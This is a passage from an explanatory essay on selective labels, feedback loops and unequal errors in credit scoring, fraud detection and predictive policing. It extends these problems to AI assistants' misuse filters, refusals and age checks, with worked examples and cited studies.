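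### Guessing what rejected applicants would have done

Reject inference means estimating the missing outcomes. The crudest method counts every rejected applicant as a default, which in the example gives the worst case of 82%. *The Hidden Challenge of Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, an article for practitioners, warns that this method makes people who resemble past rejects look riskier with every refit.

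Extrapolation fits a model to the approved applicants and applies it to the rejected ones. In the example, it would give everyone a 10% risk. This is reasonable if the lender's decisions depended only on facts in the model's data, since an approved and a rejected applicant with the same file then carry the same risk. It goes wrong when staff overrule the score because of something missing from that data, such as a court judgment. A variant called parcelling assumes that rejected applicants are riskier than approved ones with the same score, but the analyst has to decide by how much.

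Reweighting gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones. If a lender approved one in ten people with short credit histories, each approved person in that group counts ten times. The method can't work for a group in which the lender approved nobody, because there is no one to reweight.

A lender can also buy data from a credit bureau to see whether a rejected applicant borrowed elsewhere and repaid. But the other lender may have offered a smaller loan or a lower rate, and someone who repaid $500 might not have repaid $5,000. Applicants whom every lender refused still have no outcome to learn from.

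Kozodoi and colleagues trained models with several of these methods and tested them on borrowers Monedo had approved at random. They measured how many bad loans the lender would have made with each model if it had accepted the 20% to 40% of applicants the model rated safest.

| Method | What it assumes about rejected applicants | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring them | They can be left out | 23.9% |
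| Counting all as bad | None would repay | 31.4% |
| Credit bureau scores | An outside score shows who would repay | 25.1% |
| Extrapolation with a cut-off | They behave like accepted applicants with similar files | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | They are riskier by an amount the analyst chooses | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | Similar accepted applicants can stand in for them | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | A model can label the clearest cases | 22.1% |

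Most of the methods did no better than ignoring the rejected applicants. The last method, which Kozodoi and colleagues designed, leaves out rejected applicants who are very unlike anyone the lender accepted and those nearly identical to accepted applicants. It then labels only the remaining cases where a simple model is most confident, retrains, and repeats. It improved on ignoring the rejected applicants by less than two percentage points.

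They had more success measuring how bad a model was. Their method gives each rejected applicant a random outcome, with odds based on an old score, and averages the model's results over many draws. This cut the typical error in predicting the bad-loan rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. A lender that knows its model is worse than it looks can at least approve fewer loans. In their profit calculations, better measurement raised the return on each dollar lent by as much as 5.7 points, and better training raised it by as much as 2.1.

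None of this deals well with hidden reasons for a rejection. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2023) propose comparing decision-makers. If a strict loan officer approves 20% of applicants and a lenient one approves 60% of a comparable group, the lenient officer's loans show how some of the people the strict one refused would have behaved. This can't help with applicants both would refuse.

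Statisticians can also look for a "shadow variable", a fact that predicts default but played no part in the lender's decision once the applicant's other characteristics and true risk are taken into account. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found no usable one in either of two credit-scoring applications. Such variables are almost bound to be rare in lending, because a lender that finds a fact that predicts default will use it to make decisions.

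A more cautious approach is to accept a range. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) limits how much the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases with the same characteristics. In the example, approved applicants have odds of default of 1 to 9. If the odds for rejected applicants are between half and twice that, their default rate is between 5.3% and 18.2%, and the rate for all 1,000 is between 6.2% and 16.5%. That is much narrower than 2% to 82%, but the analyst chose the factor of two, and it could easily be too small. If Monedo accepted 30% of its applicants, the middle of its historical range, the figures above imply that the odds of going bad were more than five times higher among those it rejected. Their files would have shown some of that difference, but perhaps not all of it.

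### Paying to find out

Random approval needs fewer assumptions than these methods, and it may not need many loans. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested it on three real datasets by approving a fraction of the applicants whom a model would have rejected. Approving 2% to 5% of them was enough to show how severe the bias was, at almost no cost. They also found that a lender watching only its model's accuracy would decide against random approval, even though it improved the lender's rejections. Their earlier paper, *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (2025), found that accuracy falls only slightly when models train only on approved applicants, so a lender could easily overlook the problem.

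When a lender approves some people it would normally reject, it can save money by choosing only those just below the cut-off, who are the least risky. With a cut-off of 653, it might approve some applicants who score between 630 and 652. This is a good way to check whether 653 is the right cut-off, but it reveals little about people who score 500.

The lender can also choose which missing outcomes to pursue. Mansouri took loans with known repayments, hid some of them and then revealed about 16% of the hidden ones. Revealing the most informative ones removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about losses above a set threshold, compared with 16% when the choice was random. However, this method recovers outcomes that already exist somewhere, such as the records of a patient who went to another hospital, so it can't help with people who never got a loan and have no repayment record.

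### Retraining on a filtered population

Selective labels cause more trouble when a lender retrains repeatedly, because each model decides whose outcomes the next one will see. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how far wrong this can go. (Performative prediction, where using a prediction changes the outcomes or data it is meant to predict, is the subject of the next section.)

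Their proof uses a very simple case in which one applicant in ten has a long credit history and everyone would repay. The model has a single weight, which raises the predicted chance of repayment for people with a long history and lowers it equally for everyone else. If the weight starts out positive, the lender approves only people with a long history, and they all repay. Retraining on their loans pushes the weight as high as it can go, so the model predicts even more confidently that the other 90% will default. Retraining on every applicant's outcome would have set the weight to zero, and the lender would have approved them all.

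The remedy that Valdrighi and colleagues propose is to train on the actual outcomes of accepted applicants and on a worst case for the rejected ones. Let p be a rejected applicant's unknown chance of repaying. Let ℓ₁ be the penalty that training gives the model's prediction if the person would repay, and ℓ₀ the penalty if they wouldn't. The expected penalty is

ℓ₀ + p × (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)

If the lender can put p between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, the expected penalty is largest at l or u, because it is linear in p. The method trains on a smooth approximation that is never below this maximum.

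A lender can set limits on a rejected applicant's chance of repaying by looking at accepted applicants with similar characteristics. Suppose accepted applicants who score 40 points above a rejected applicant repay 80% of the time, and the repayment rate changes by at most half a percentage point for each point of score. The rejected applicant's chance of repaying is then between 60% and 100%. As successive models accept different people, the lender has more similar accepted applicants to compare with, and the range narrows.

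Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this keeps the model within a bounded distance of the one that retraining with complete outcomes would produce. They also simulated 400 rounds of lending with 100,000 applicants each. The average gap between the limits for rejected applicants fell to about 8 percentage points, and the method ended closer to the model trained on complete outcomes than the alternatives they tried did.

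For these tests, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed they knew how much repayment rates can differ between similar applicants. The results barely worsened when this number was off by 50%. But a lender with a strict cut-off can't learn the number from accepted applicants alone, because repayment might drop sharply just below the cut-off. In a further experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small group of randomly accepted applicants, so even this method may need some random approvals.

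### Fraud labels that depend on the alerts

Card companies let most payments through, so they eventually hear about many of the frauds they miss. However, investigators label flagged payments quickly, while the labels for all other payments arrive later and depend on cardholders' complaints.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that a model trained only on investigated payments was better at picking the riskiest cards for investigators than one trained on both those payments and the ones whose labels arrived later. But it was by far the worst at ranking payments in general, since it had seen hardly any ordinary ones. They got better results by training a separate model on each group and averaging the two scores. When they joined data from different months to imitate a sudden change in behaviour, the precision of this combination fell by 7.7%, compared with 12.5% for a model that used only the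 delayed labels.

They also reweighted the investigated payments to make them more representative, which made the alerts less precise. The system selects payments for investigation because they look like fraud, so the correction gave the least weight to the payments most likely to be fraudulent. The same correction worked in a comparison where they instead sampled at random from purchases above €500.

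A company could instead ask investigators to check some unflagged payments at random, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think investigators would ignore such requests. About 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, so an investigator who checked five random payments a day would find about one fraud every 100 days, and would have five fewer checks for suspicious cards. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) studies ways to choose payments that would teach the model more than random ones. But random checks can also show how often both the model and the cardholder miss a fraud, which a company can't learn by counting complaints.

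### Missing outcomes in AI assistants

When an assistant refuses a request, the company never learns what the user would have done with the answer. It seldom learns what users do with the answers they get, either. A lender can see from its accounts whether a borrower repaid, but a user who gets an explanation of how some malware works may just close the window. If the user then attacks someone, the victim probably won't know that an assistant was involved, whereas a cardholder can see a fraudulent payment on the statement.

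Suppose a company gets 1,000 ambiguous requests, answers 200 of them and later links 20 of those to attacks. A lender with the same numbers would know that the other 180 people had repaid. The company can't be sure that the other 180 users did no harm, so the true rate of misuse across all 1,000 requests could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. The worst-case method from lending is of little use here because it needs reliable outcomes for the accepted cases.

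The labels these companies do have are mostly verdicts by a classifier or a human reviewer on whether a conversation breaks the rules. A model trained on these labels learns to predict the verdict. If reviewers tend to mistake crime writers for criminals, the model will too, and it will score well when the company tests it against those reviewers' decisions. When reviewers mainly see conversations that a detector has already flagged, their verdicts also cover few of the conversations it let through.

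*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests learning from human decisions where people are very confident, and from observed outcomes elsewhere. An assistant could use this approach for clear violations, but it would have few observed outcomes to learn from in the remaining cases. Reviewers can also all agree about an ambiguous question and still be wrong about what the user intended.

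Verdicts are more reliable when the harm is in the text itself. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the fields with selective labels, but a moderator can reread a removed post to decide whether it was abusive. A company could similarly have its model draft an answer to a refused request without sending it, then ask an expert how much the draft would help an attacker. This would show whether the answer was dangerous, but the company still wouldn't know whether the person who asked for it was dangerous.

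There are three other partial substitutes for repayment data:

- **Successful appeals** can reveal false positives, but only among people who know they were restricted and bother to appeal. They reveal nothing about attackers whom the system missed.
- **Seeded test traffic** consists of requests that the company's own testers write and send through the system. The testers know which ones are malicious, so they can measure both kinds of error. But the results apply only to attacks the testers thought of, and the company still doesn't know how common real attacks are.
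- **Later investigations** come closest to recording a default. Police or security researchers may trace an attack back to an account, which the company can then compare with its earlier scores. These cases are rare and arrive late, and they favour attackers who were careless or did enough damage to attract attention.

Random review of unflagged users would also help, but it would find few malicious ones. In the earlier example of a service with a million users, the detector missed 100 malicious users among the 989,110 it didn't flag. Reviewers would have to read the private conversations of about 10,000 randomly chosen people to find one of them.

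The methods used in lending are much better suited to age prediction, because the company can check a user's age. At present, the checks that OpenAI describes mostly produce selective labels, because adults placed in the teen version have a reason to verify their age, while a 15-year-old whom the model takes for an adult has none. If 1,500 of 10,000 people in the teen version prove they are adults, the model was wrong about at least 15% of that group, and the share could be far higher if many adults didn't bother to verify. OpenAI could invite a random sample of users from both versions to verify their age, perhaps for a small payment. Some would decline, and the sample would be biased if teenagers declined more often, but the company would learn something about both kinds of error without giving anyone a dangerous answer.

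Random approval could also work for requests where a mistake does little damage. An AI company might relax a filter for a random 2% of borderline questions about computer security and see what the users ask next. If a user then asks how to break into a named business's network, the company learns more about that user than it did from the first question. Most users won't reveal anything, so this would produce fewer labels than approving the same number of loans.

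Answering requests at random as an experiment would be indefensible for the most dangerous requests. When a lender approves 50 people at random, the most it can lose is the money it lent, and the loss is mainly its own. But suppose one in 10,000 people who ask for help with a deadly pathogen would use the answer to kill 100,000 people. Each answer would then lead to ten deaths on average. The experiment would also probably mislead the company. If it answered 1,000 of these requests at random, there would be about a 90% chance that no attack followed and the requests looked safe.

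## Scores that help to bring about what they predict

Selective labels hide what rejected applicants would have done, but a lender's decisions can also affect the outcomes it sees. Suppose a model rates a borrower as risky, so the lender charges 40% interest instead of 20%. The higher payments are harder to keep up with, and the borrower defaults. The prediction was correct, but the borrower might have repaid the loan at 20%.

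A prediction can also seem to come true because people looked harder for what it predicted. If a model expects crime in a neighbourhood and the police patrol it more, they will find more crime there, even if the residents commit no more than before. The extra patrols change only what the police record, whereas the high interest rate changes what the borrower does. Pagan and colleagues call the lending case an "outcome" loop and count the policing case as a "model" loop. The lender might therefore prevent some defaults by charging less, while the police could correct their records by allowing for how often they patrolled each place.

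### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out the mathematics that covers both loops. Normally a model builder looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues let the population depend on the model. Let θ stand for the model's settings, such as the points on a scorecard. D(θ) is the mix of people and outcomes that appears once the lender uses that model, and ℓ(Z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on one case, Z. The performative risk is the model's average penalty on the data that its own use produces:

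PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

Each round of retraining fits a new model to the data that appeared under the old one:

new θ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(old θ)

A model is performatively stable if this step gives back the same model.

For example, suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the lender's lowest interest rate. For each percentage point of default the model predicts, the lender raises the rate enough to cause another half a point of actual default. When the model first predicts 10%, 15% of the borrowers default. After retraining, it predicts 15%, and 17.5% of them default. With further retraining, both figures approach 20%, where the prediction matches the outcome and retraining no longer changes it. The model then looks accurate, although the lender's higher rates cause half of the defaults.

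Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model whenever

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε measures how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. γ measures how steeply the average penalty rises on either side of the best model, and β limits how abruptly the penalty's slope can change. If the penalty in the example is half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, so the condition is ε < 1. In the example ε is 0.5, so the remaining gap halves every round. If each percentage point of predicted risk instead added 1.2 points to the default rate, the predictions would rise from 10% to 22%, then 36%, then 54%, and keep rising until everyone defaulted.

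A stable model can still be bad for people, and so can the model with the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction made about it. The coin lands heads 70% of the time when the prediction is 50%, and each 10 points added to the prediction raise the chance of heads by one percentage point. The stable prediction is 72.2%, which is also how often the coin then lands heads. But the prediction with the lowest performative risk is 75%. It is slightly wrong, since the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A lender that cared only about accuracy could likewise prefer a model that pushes likely defaulters closer to certain default.

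Real lenders also retrain on limited samples. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a chance error in one round of retraining affects the data for the next, so the usual margins of error around a retrained model can be much too narrow. One of the paper's tests used a language-model router, which influenced the responses it later learned from.

### How much a higher interest rate raises default

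The half point in the example was invented, and the real figure is hard to estimate. Borrowers who pay high rates default more often, but lenders charge risky people more in the first place, and the people who accept a high rate may be the most desperate.

Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated these effects with 58,000 letters offering former clients of a South African lender loans at randomly chosen interest rates. After people had agreed to borrow, some learned that they would pay a lower rate than the letter had offered. Among borrowers who had accepted the same high offer, any difference in default between those who got the discount and those who didn't must come from the rate they paid. Among borrowers who paid the same low rate, any difference between those who had accepted a higher offer and those who hadn't must come from who chose to borrow. The lender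 also promised some borrowers, again at random, cheap future loans if they repaid this one on time.

Karlan and Zinman estimate that perhaps 13% to 21% of defaults happened because borrowers changed their behaviour in response to the terms. In an earlier working paper (Karlan and Zinman, 2007), they estimated 7% to 16%, so neither range is very firm. In that version, a lower rate on the current loan didn't generally improve repayment, but the promise of cheap loans later improved it substantially. The lower rate may have had little effect because people who can't pay all their debts pay the most expensive one first, so a lender that gives a discount is repaid later. The strong effect of the promise suggests that a bad score may do more damage by taking away the reward for repaying than by raising the cost of the current loan.

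A larger experiment in Mexico also found that interest rates had a small effect on default. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) studied 144,000 people who already had a bank's credit card, so the interest rate couldn't affect who signed up. The bank randomly assigned each of them an annual rate of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45% for 26 months. About 19% defaulted, and cutting the rate from 45% to 15% reduced this by only 2.5 percentage points. Regulators at Mexico's central bank had predicted a reduction of 8.6 points. Among the newest customers, who defaulted most, the cut had no effect.

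Losing a job raised the chance of default by 7.6 percentage points over 18 months, about seven times the effect of the rate change over the same period. Castellanos and colleagues calculate that each peso of lost cash had a similar effect whether the cause was a lost job or a higher card payment, and that job loss had a larger effect overall because it cost people more pesos.

These figures give a rough idea of ε. If the effect is proportional, each extra point of interest adds about 0.08 points of default. A lender that charged one more point of interest for each point of predicted risk would turn a 10% risk into about 10.9%, and retraining would settle almost immediately. To reach an ε of 1, it would have to add 12 points of interest for each point of risk. So charging riskier borrowers more does cause some defaults, but at least for this card it explains only a small part of them.

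Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, suggest that a lender could deal with the loop by predicting a borrower's default risk at each interest rate it might charge. The risk might be 12% at one rate, for example, and 15% at another. To estimate these risks, the lender would need data on similar borrowers who paid different rates, but a lender that sets every rate by risk score has few such borrowers.

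### Loans that lower later scores

Lending to someone can also hurt them. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues model how one round of lending changes a group's average credit score. For each score, they multiply the share of the group with that score by the chance of approval and by the expected change in score after a loan. They then add up the results to get the change in the group's average.

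Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes off 150. Someone with a 17% risk of default, the cut-off from the German credit data, can expect to gain 16 points. At a 25% risk the expected change is zero, and at 35% it is a loss of 20 points. A lender that rejects anyone above a 17% risk to make a profit therefore raises the average score of its borrowers. If a rule requires it to approve the same share of two groups, it may have to approve people in the lower-scoring group whose risk is well above 25%, and that group's average can fall.

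Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-seeking lender never lowers a group's average score, as long as every loan that is profitable also raises the borrower's expected score. Rules that require equal treatment can raise the average or lower it. They are less likely to lower it if the lender had been underestimating the group's ability to repay. But in the model, a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged, so a lender that refused an entire group would not harm that group by this measure, even as other groups' scores rose.

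### Predictions that prevent their own outcome

Some predictions are made so that people can prevent the predicted outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two examples from hospitals. A model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted can prompt extra care that keeps them at home. But when a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction look correct.

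Retraining can undo the benefit of a useful prediction. Suppose 40% of a certain group of patients would normally return to hospital, and the hospital gives extra care to any group with a predicted risk above 30%. With the extra care, only 20% return. The retrained model now predicts 20%, so the hospital stops the extra care and the return rate goes back to 40%. If the hospital keeps retraining the model, its prediction could alternate between 40% and 20% forever. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which no stable model exists.

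The hospital could avoid this by predicting what would happen without the extra care. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, a model of this kind stays the same when the hospital retrains it. It would keep predicting 40%, the number the hospital needs to decide who should get the care, even though this would look like a large error when only 20% of patients returned. That number is hard to estimate once everyone at high risk is getting help.

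AI companies will have the same difficulty with users in crisis. If ChatGPT responds carefully because a safety summary mentions suicide, and the user comes to no harm, the company can't tell from that one case whether the summary was a false alarm or the careful response helped.

### Finding more by looking harder

The best-known evidence on the measurement loop comes from police software that forecasts where crime will happen. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas where most residents were poor and non-white had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest.

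Lum and Isaac then ran the arrest records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. The algorithm would have targeted black residents about twice as often as white residents, though the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This disparity appeared even without a feedback loop, because the arrest records were already skewed. To simulate a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those finds to the next day's data. The gap between forecast crime in the targeted areas and elsewhere then kept widening.

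This was a simulation, and Lum and Isaac chose the 20% themselves. The Markup (2021) also points out that the study didn't use predictions made by PredPol. The study shows how such a loop could work, but it doesn't measure how strong the loop was in any real city.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explain the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in neighbourhood A, and black balls for recorded crimes in B. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to patrol, then put it back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck, and the police never learn that the rates are equal. When a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, all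 patrols eventually go to B.

The loop can be very slow, however. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, the model's average behaviour implies that the police would have to find about 150,000 crimes before B got twice as many patrols as A. It runs faster if the gap in crime is larger or if old records disappear, since recent patrols then count for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas where the correct split was 57% to 43%, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all the patrols went to one area. Adding crimes reported by residents made the split less extreme but did not correct it.

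Their remedy is to give less weight to crimes found in places the police patrol more often. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police add to the record only 10% of the crimes they find in A, and 90% of those they find in B. If crime rates are equal, both neighbourhoods then add to the record at the same speed. In the simulations, this brought the forecasts back close to the correct split, though they still fluctuated a good deal. The remedy assumes that a patrol is equally likely to notice a given crime in either place. If officers search people more aggressively in A, adjusting for the number of patrols won't correct for that.

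*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a more reassuring result from a field trial in Los Angeles. Officers in three police divisions received a daily map of 20 small target areas, picked by an algorithm on randomly chosen days and by a human analyst on the others. The proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested were about the same either way. Police made roughly twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts', but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

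The algorithm in this trial used reports of burglaries and car thefts, which mostly come from victims, so extra patrols couldn't add many crimes to the data by looking for them. That probably made a runaway loop much less likely than with drug arrests. But the trial only compared the algorithm with human analysts, who may have had the same biases, and Brantingham and colleagues say the trial can't be used to judge whether the arrests were fair. Patrols may also prevent crime. Reported crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', although the trial was too small to establish that the algorithm did better. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, PredPol's founders co-wrote a study reporting a small reduction in crime, while RAND, a research organisation, found no reduction with a similar tool in Louisiana.

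So patrols can raise or lower recorded crime, depending on whether the records come from officers or from victims. Flags on an AI assistant's users are more like drug arrests than crimes reported by victims, because the company's own detector produces them and hardly any victims report what it missed.

### A student stuck behind a strict filter

Anthropic lifts its enhanced safety filters after a period with few or no violations. Because these filters are more sensitive, they register more apparent violations, so a harmless user could have trouble getting them lifted.

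A hypothetical student asks an assistant about computer security and never intends any harm. The normal filter falsely flags the student's questions once a week on average, while a stricter filter flags the same questions four times a week. The assistant switches to the stricter filter after a week with three or more flags and switches back after a week with at most one. These numbers are invented, because the companies don't publish their own.

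If the flags arrive independently, the number in a week follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ flags, the chance of exactly k is λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!. This gives:

- chance of entering strict mode in a normal week: 1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + ½) = 8.0%
- chance of leaving after a strict week: e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4) = 9.2%

In the long run, the student must enter strict mode as often as they leave it. If s is the share of weeks in strict mode, then s × 9.2% = (1 − s) × 8.0%, so s is 47%. Each spell in strict mode lasts 11 weeks on average. The student's record also looks worse than it should, with an average of 2.4 flags a week instead of one. A reviewer might reasonably take that as proof that the restriction was needed.

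The simplest remedy is to keep the strict filter running but decide when to lift it by counting only the messages that the normal filter would have flagged. If both settings use the same detector with different cut-offs, the company can record both results for every message with almost no extra work. With this change, the chance of leaving after a strict week rises to e⁻¹ × (1 + 1), or 74%, and the student spends only 10% of weeks in strict mode.

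This also makes it easier for malicious users to leave strict mode. Suppose one of them averages three flags a week under the normal filter and 12 under the strict one. This user almost never leaves strict mode under the original rule, but spends 26% of weeks outside it under the remedy. The company can recover most of the lost protection by requiring two quiet weeks in a row. Or it can follow Ensign and colleagues and count each flag from the strict filter as a quarter of a flag.

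| Condition for leaving strict mode | Student's time in strict mode | Malicious user's time in strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| One week with at most one flag from the strict filter | 47% | almost 100% |
| One week with at most one flag at normal sensitivity | 10% | 74% |
| Two such weeks in a row | 20% | 95% |
| One week with at most four flags from the strict filter, each counted as a quarter | 11% | 99% |

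Discounting looks best here only because the strict filter quadruples both users' flags. If the filter instead added three false flags a week for every user, the malicious user would get six flags a week instead of 12, and discounting would keep them in strict mode for only 67% of weeks. Requiring two quiet weeks at normal sensitivity would still keep them there for 95% of weeks, so it is probably the safer choice for a company that doesn't know how its strict filter affects different users.

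In its description, Anthropic doesn't say which sensitivity it uses when deciding whether to lift the filters. The problem would be smaller if it counted only violations confirmed by a human reviewer who didn't know the user was already under restriction.

### How refusals might change what people ask

The calculation assumes that the student keeps asking the same questions. But a refusal may also change what the student does, and then both kinds of loop operate at once.

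The student might reword a blocked question and try again, perhaps several times. If this raised the number of flags at normal sensitivity during strict weeks from one to two, the student would spend 17% of weeks in strict mode under the simple remedy instead of 10%. Repeated rewording also looks a lot like an attacker probing the filter. So the restriction could cause the behaviour that seems to justify it, much as a higher interest rate can cause a default.

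Or the student might stop asking about security for a while. The student would then be flagged less often, and the company would lift the restriction, perhaps concluding that it had worked. A malicious user who gave up would leave the same record.

Some people will leave. Pagan and colleagues call this a "sampling" loop. Their example is voice assistants that understand non-native speakers badly. Those speakers stop using the product, so the company collects less of their speech, and the next version may understand them even less. In the earlier example, 900 defenders and 100 attackers ask for an exploit. If half of the defenders get tired of refusals and switch to another assistant while all the attackers stay, the share of attackers rises from 10% to 18%. The company would then have more reason to suspect such requests, because its refusals drove away half of the defenders.

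The lending experiments can't show which of these reactions is most common, but a company could use the same design to find out. When users reach the threshold for strict mode on low-risk topics, it could apply the stricter filter to a random half and keep the normal one for the rest. It would then compare how many messages from each group the normal filter flags, how often people reword a question, and how many stop using the assistant. Because the groups would be chosen at random, as in Mexico, any lasting difference between them would be an effect of the stricter filter.

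## Errors that fall more heavily on some groups

The student in the last example gets one false flag a week under the normal filter. Suppose another harmless student gets half as many, perhaps because the company trained its detector mostly on English like theirs. If the assistant lifts strict mode after one week with at most one flag from the strict filter, the second student spends about 3% of weeks in strict mode. The first spends 47%, which is fourteen times as much, despite getting only twice as many false flags under the normal filter.

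Disparate impact is the legal term for what happens when a neutral-looking rule burdens one group much more than another, whatever the intention. In scoring, it mostly arises because some signals act as proxies for group membership, the records on some groups are thin or noisy, or the harm being predicted is more common in one group.

### Proxies

A lender can leave race out of its model and still include facts that are correlated with race, such as where someone lives. A flexible model might also combine several weakly correlated facts to predict an applicant's race well.

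*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used logistic regression and a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, to predict default on nearly 10 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. The random forest was more accurate. It lowered the estimated risk for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers, but for only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers. In a simulated mortgage market, switching from logistic regression to the random forest widened the gap in interest rates between groups.

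But proxies for race explained little of this change. Most of it occurred because the random forest could fit more complicated relationships between default and ordinary facts such as income and credit score. A lender that removed every proxy would therefore have kept most of the disparity.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, studied mortgages on which the lender bears almost no credit risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee these loans and charge a fee set by a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. Differences in risk therefore can't justify charging one borrower more than another in the same cell of the grid. In a 2019 version of the paper, Black and Latino borrowers paid interest rates 0.079 percentage points higher than comparable borrowers to buy a home and 0.036 points higher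 to refinance, which added up to $765 million a year in extra interest. The published version lowered the total to a little over $450 million.

The 2019 version also found that gaps were more than a third smaller at lenders using algorithms than at other lenders. In the published version, the gaps on these guaranteed loans were about the same for both groups of lenders. One possible explanation is that lenders charge more to people who are less likely to shop around, and an algorithm can learn to do this as easily as a loan officer can.

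For an assistant's filter, the proxy may be the way someone writes. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on widely used collections of labelled tweets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to flag a tweet as offensive if it was written in African American English. They learned this bias from the human labels.

### Thin and noisy records

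Suppose half the people in a group have a 5% risk of default and the other half have a 29% risk, for an average of 17%. A lender with good records can tell them apart and approve the safer half. A lender with almost no records sees 17% for everyone, which is just above the cut-off of one in six from the German credit data, so it refuses them all. The safer half lose their loans because the lender can't distinguish them from the others. (If the average were just below the cut-off, the lender would approve everyone, and the thin records would help the riskier half.)

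In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that American credit scores are roughly 5% to 10% less accurate for low-income and minority applicants, mainly because these groups tend to have shorter credit files. Building a separate model for each group would have helped little. In their simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone roughly halved the gap in approval rates.

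This finding gives some reason for hope, because a lender can add information such as rent payments to a thin file. An AI company could also collect more about each user, but that would reduce users' privacy. Someone who deletes every chat gives the company a thin file on purpose, and it would be unfair to treat that as a sign of risk.

### When the harm is more common in one group

Even a detector with good records and no proxies will usually produce unequal errors across groups if their base rates differ. A group's base rate (p) is the share of its members who are risky. The detection rate (TPR) is the share of risky people the detector flags, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless people it flags, and precision (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are risky.

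As a share of the whole group, risky people with a flag make up p × TPR and harmless people with a flag make up (1 − p) × FPR. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both:

PPV = p × TPR ÷ [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

Solving for the false positive rate gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova (2017) derived this in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, which examined a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. If precision and the detection rate are the same in two groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. With a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 80%, the numbers are:

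| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Base rate | 10% | 5% |
| Risky people | 1,000 | 500 |
| Risky people flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Harmless people flagged | 800 | 400 |
| False positive rate | 800 ÷ 9,000 = 8.9% | 400 ÷ 9,500 = 4.2% |

Harmless people are about twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

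The company could bring group A's false positive rate down to 4.2%, but then either precision or the share of risky people caught has to differ between the groups. If precision stays at 50%, the company can catch only 38% of the risky people in group A, compared with 80% in group B. If it somehow keeps catching 80%, a flagged person in group A has a 68% chance of being risky, compared with 50% in group B. Only equal base rates or a perfect detector would avoid the conflict. For restrictions on an assistant's users, the false positive rate is probably the most important of the three measures, because it is the chance that a harmless member of the group will be restricted.

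The company also has to know the real base rates. Suppose the true rate is 5% in both groups, but investigators have scrutinized group A more and wrongly recorded another 500 of its members as risky. The detector flags the same 1,600 people in group A as before, including 400 of those 500. The company's records still show a precision of 50% and a false positive rate of 8.9%, which the higher recorded base rate seems to explain. In reality, the detector has flagged 1,200 of the 9,500 harmless people in group A, or 12.6%, which is three times the rate in group B.

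### Benefit fraud and tax audits

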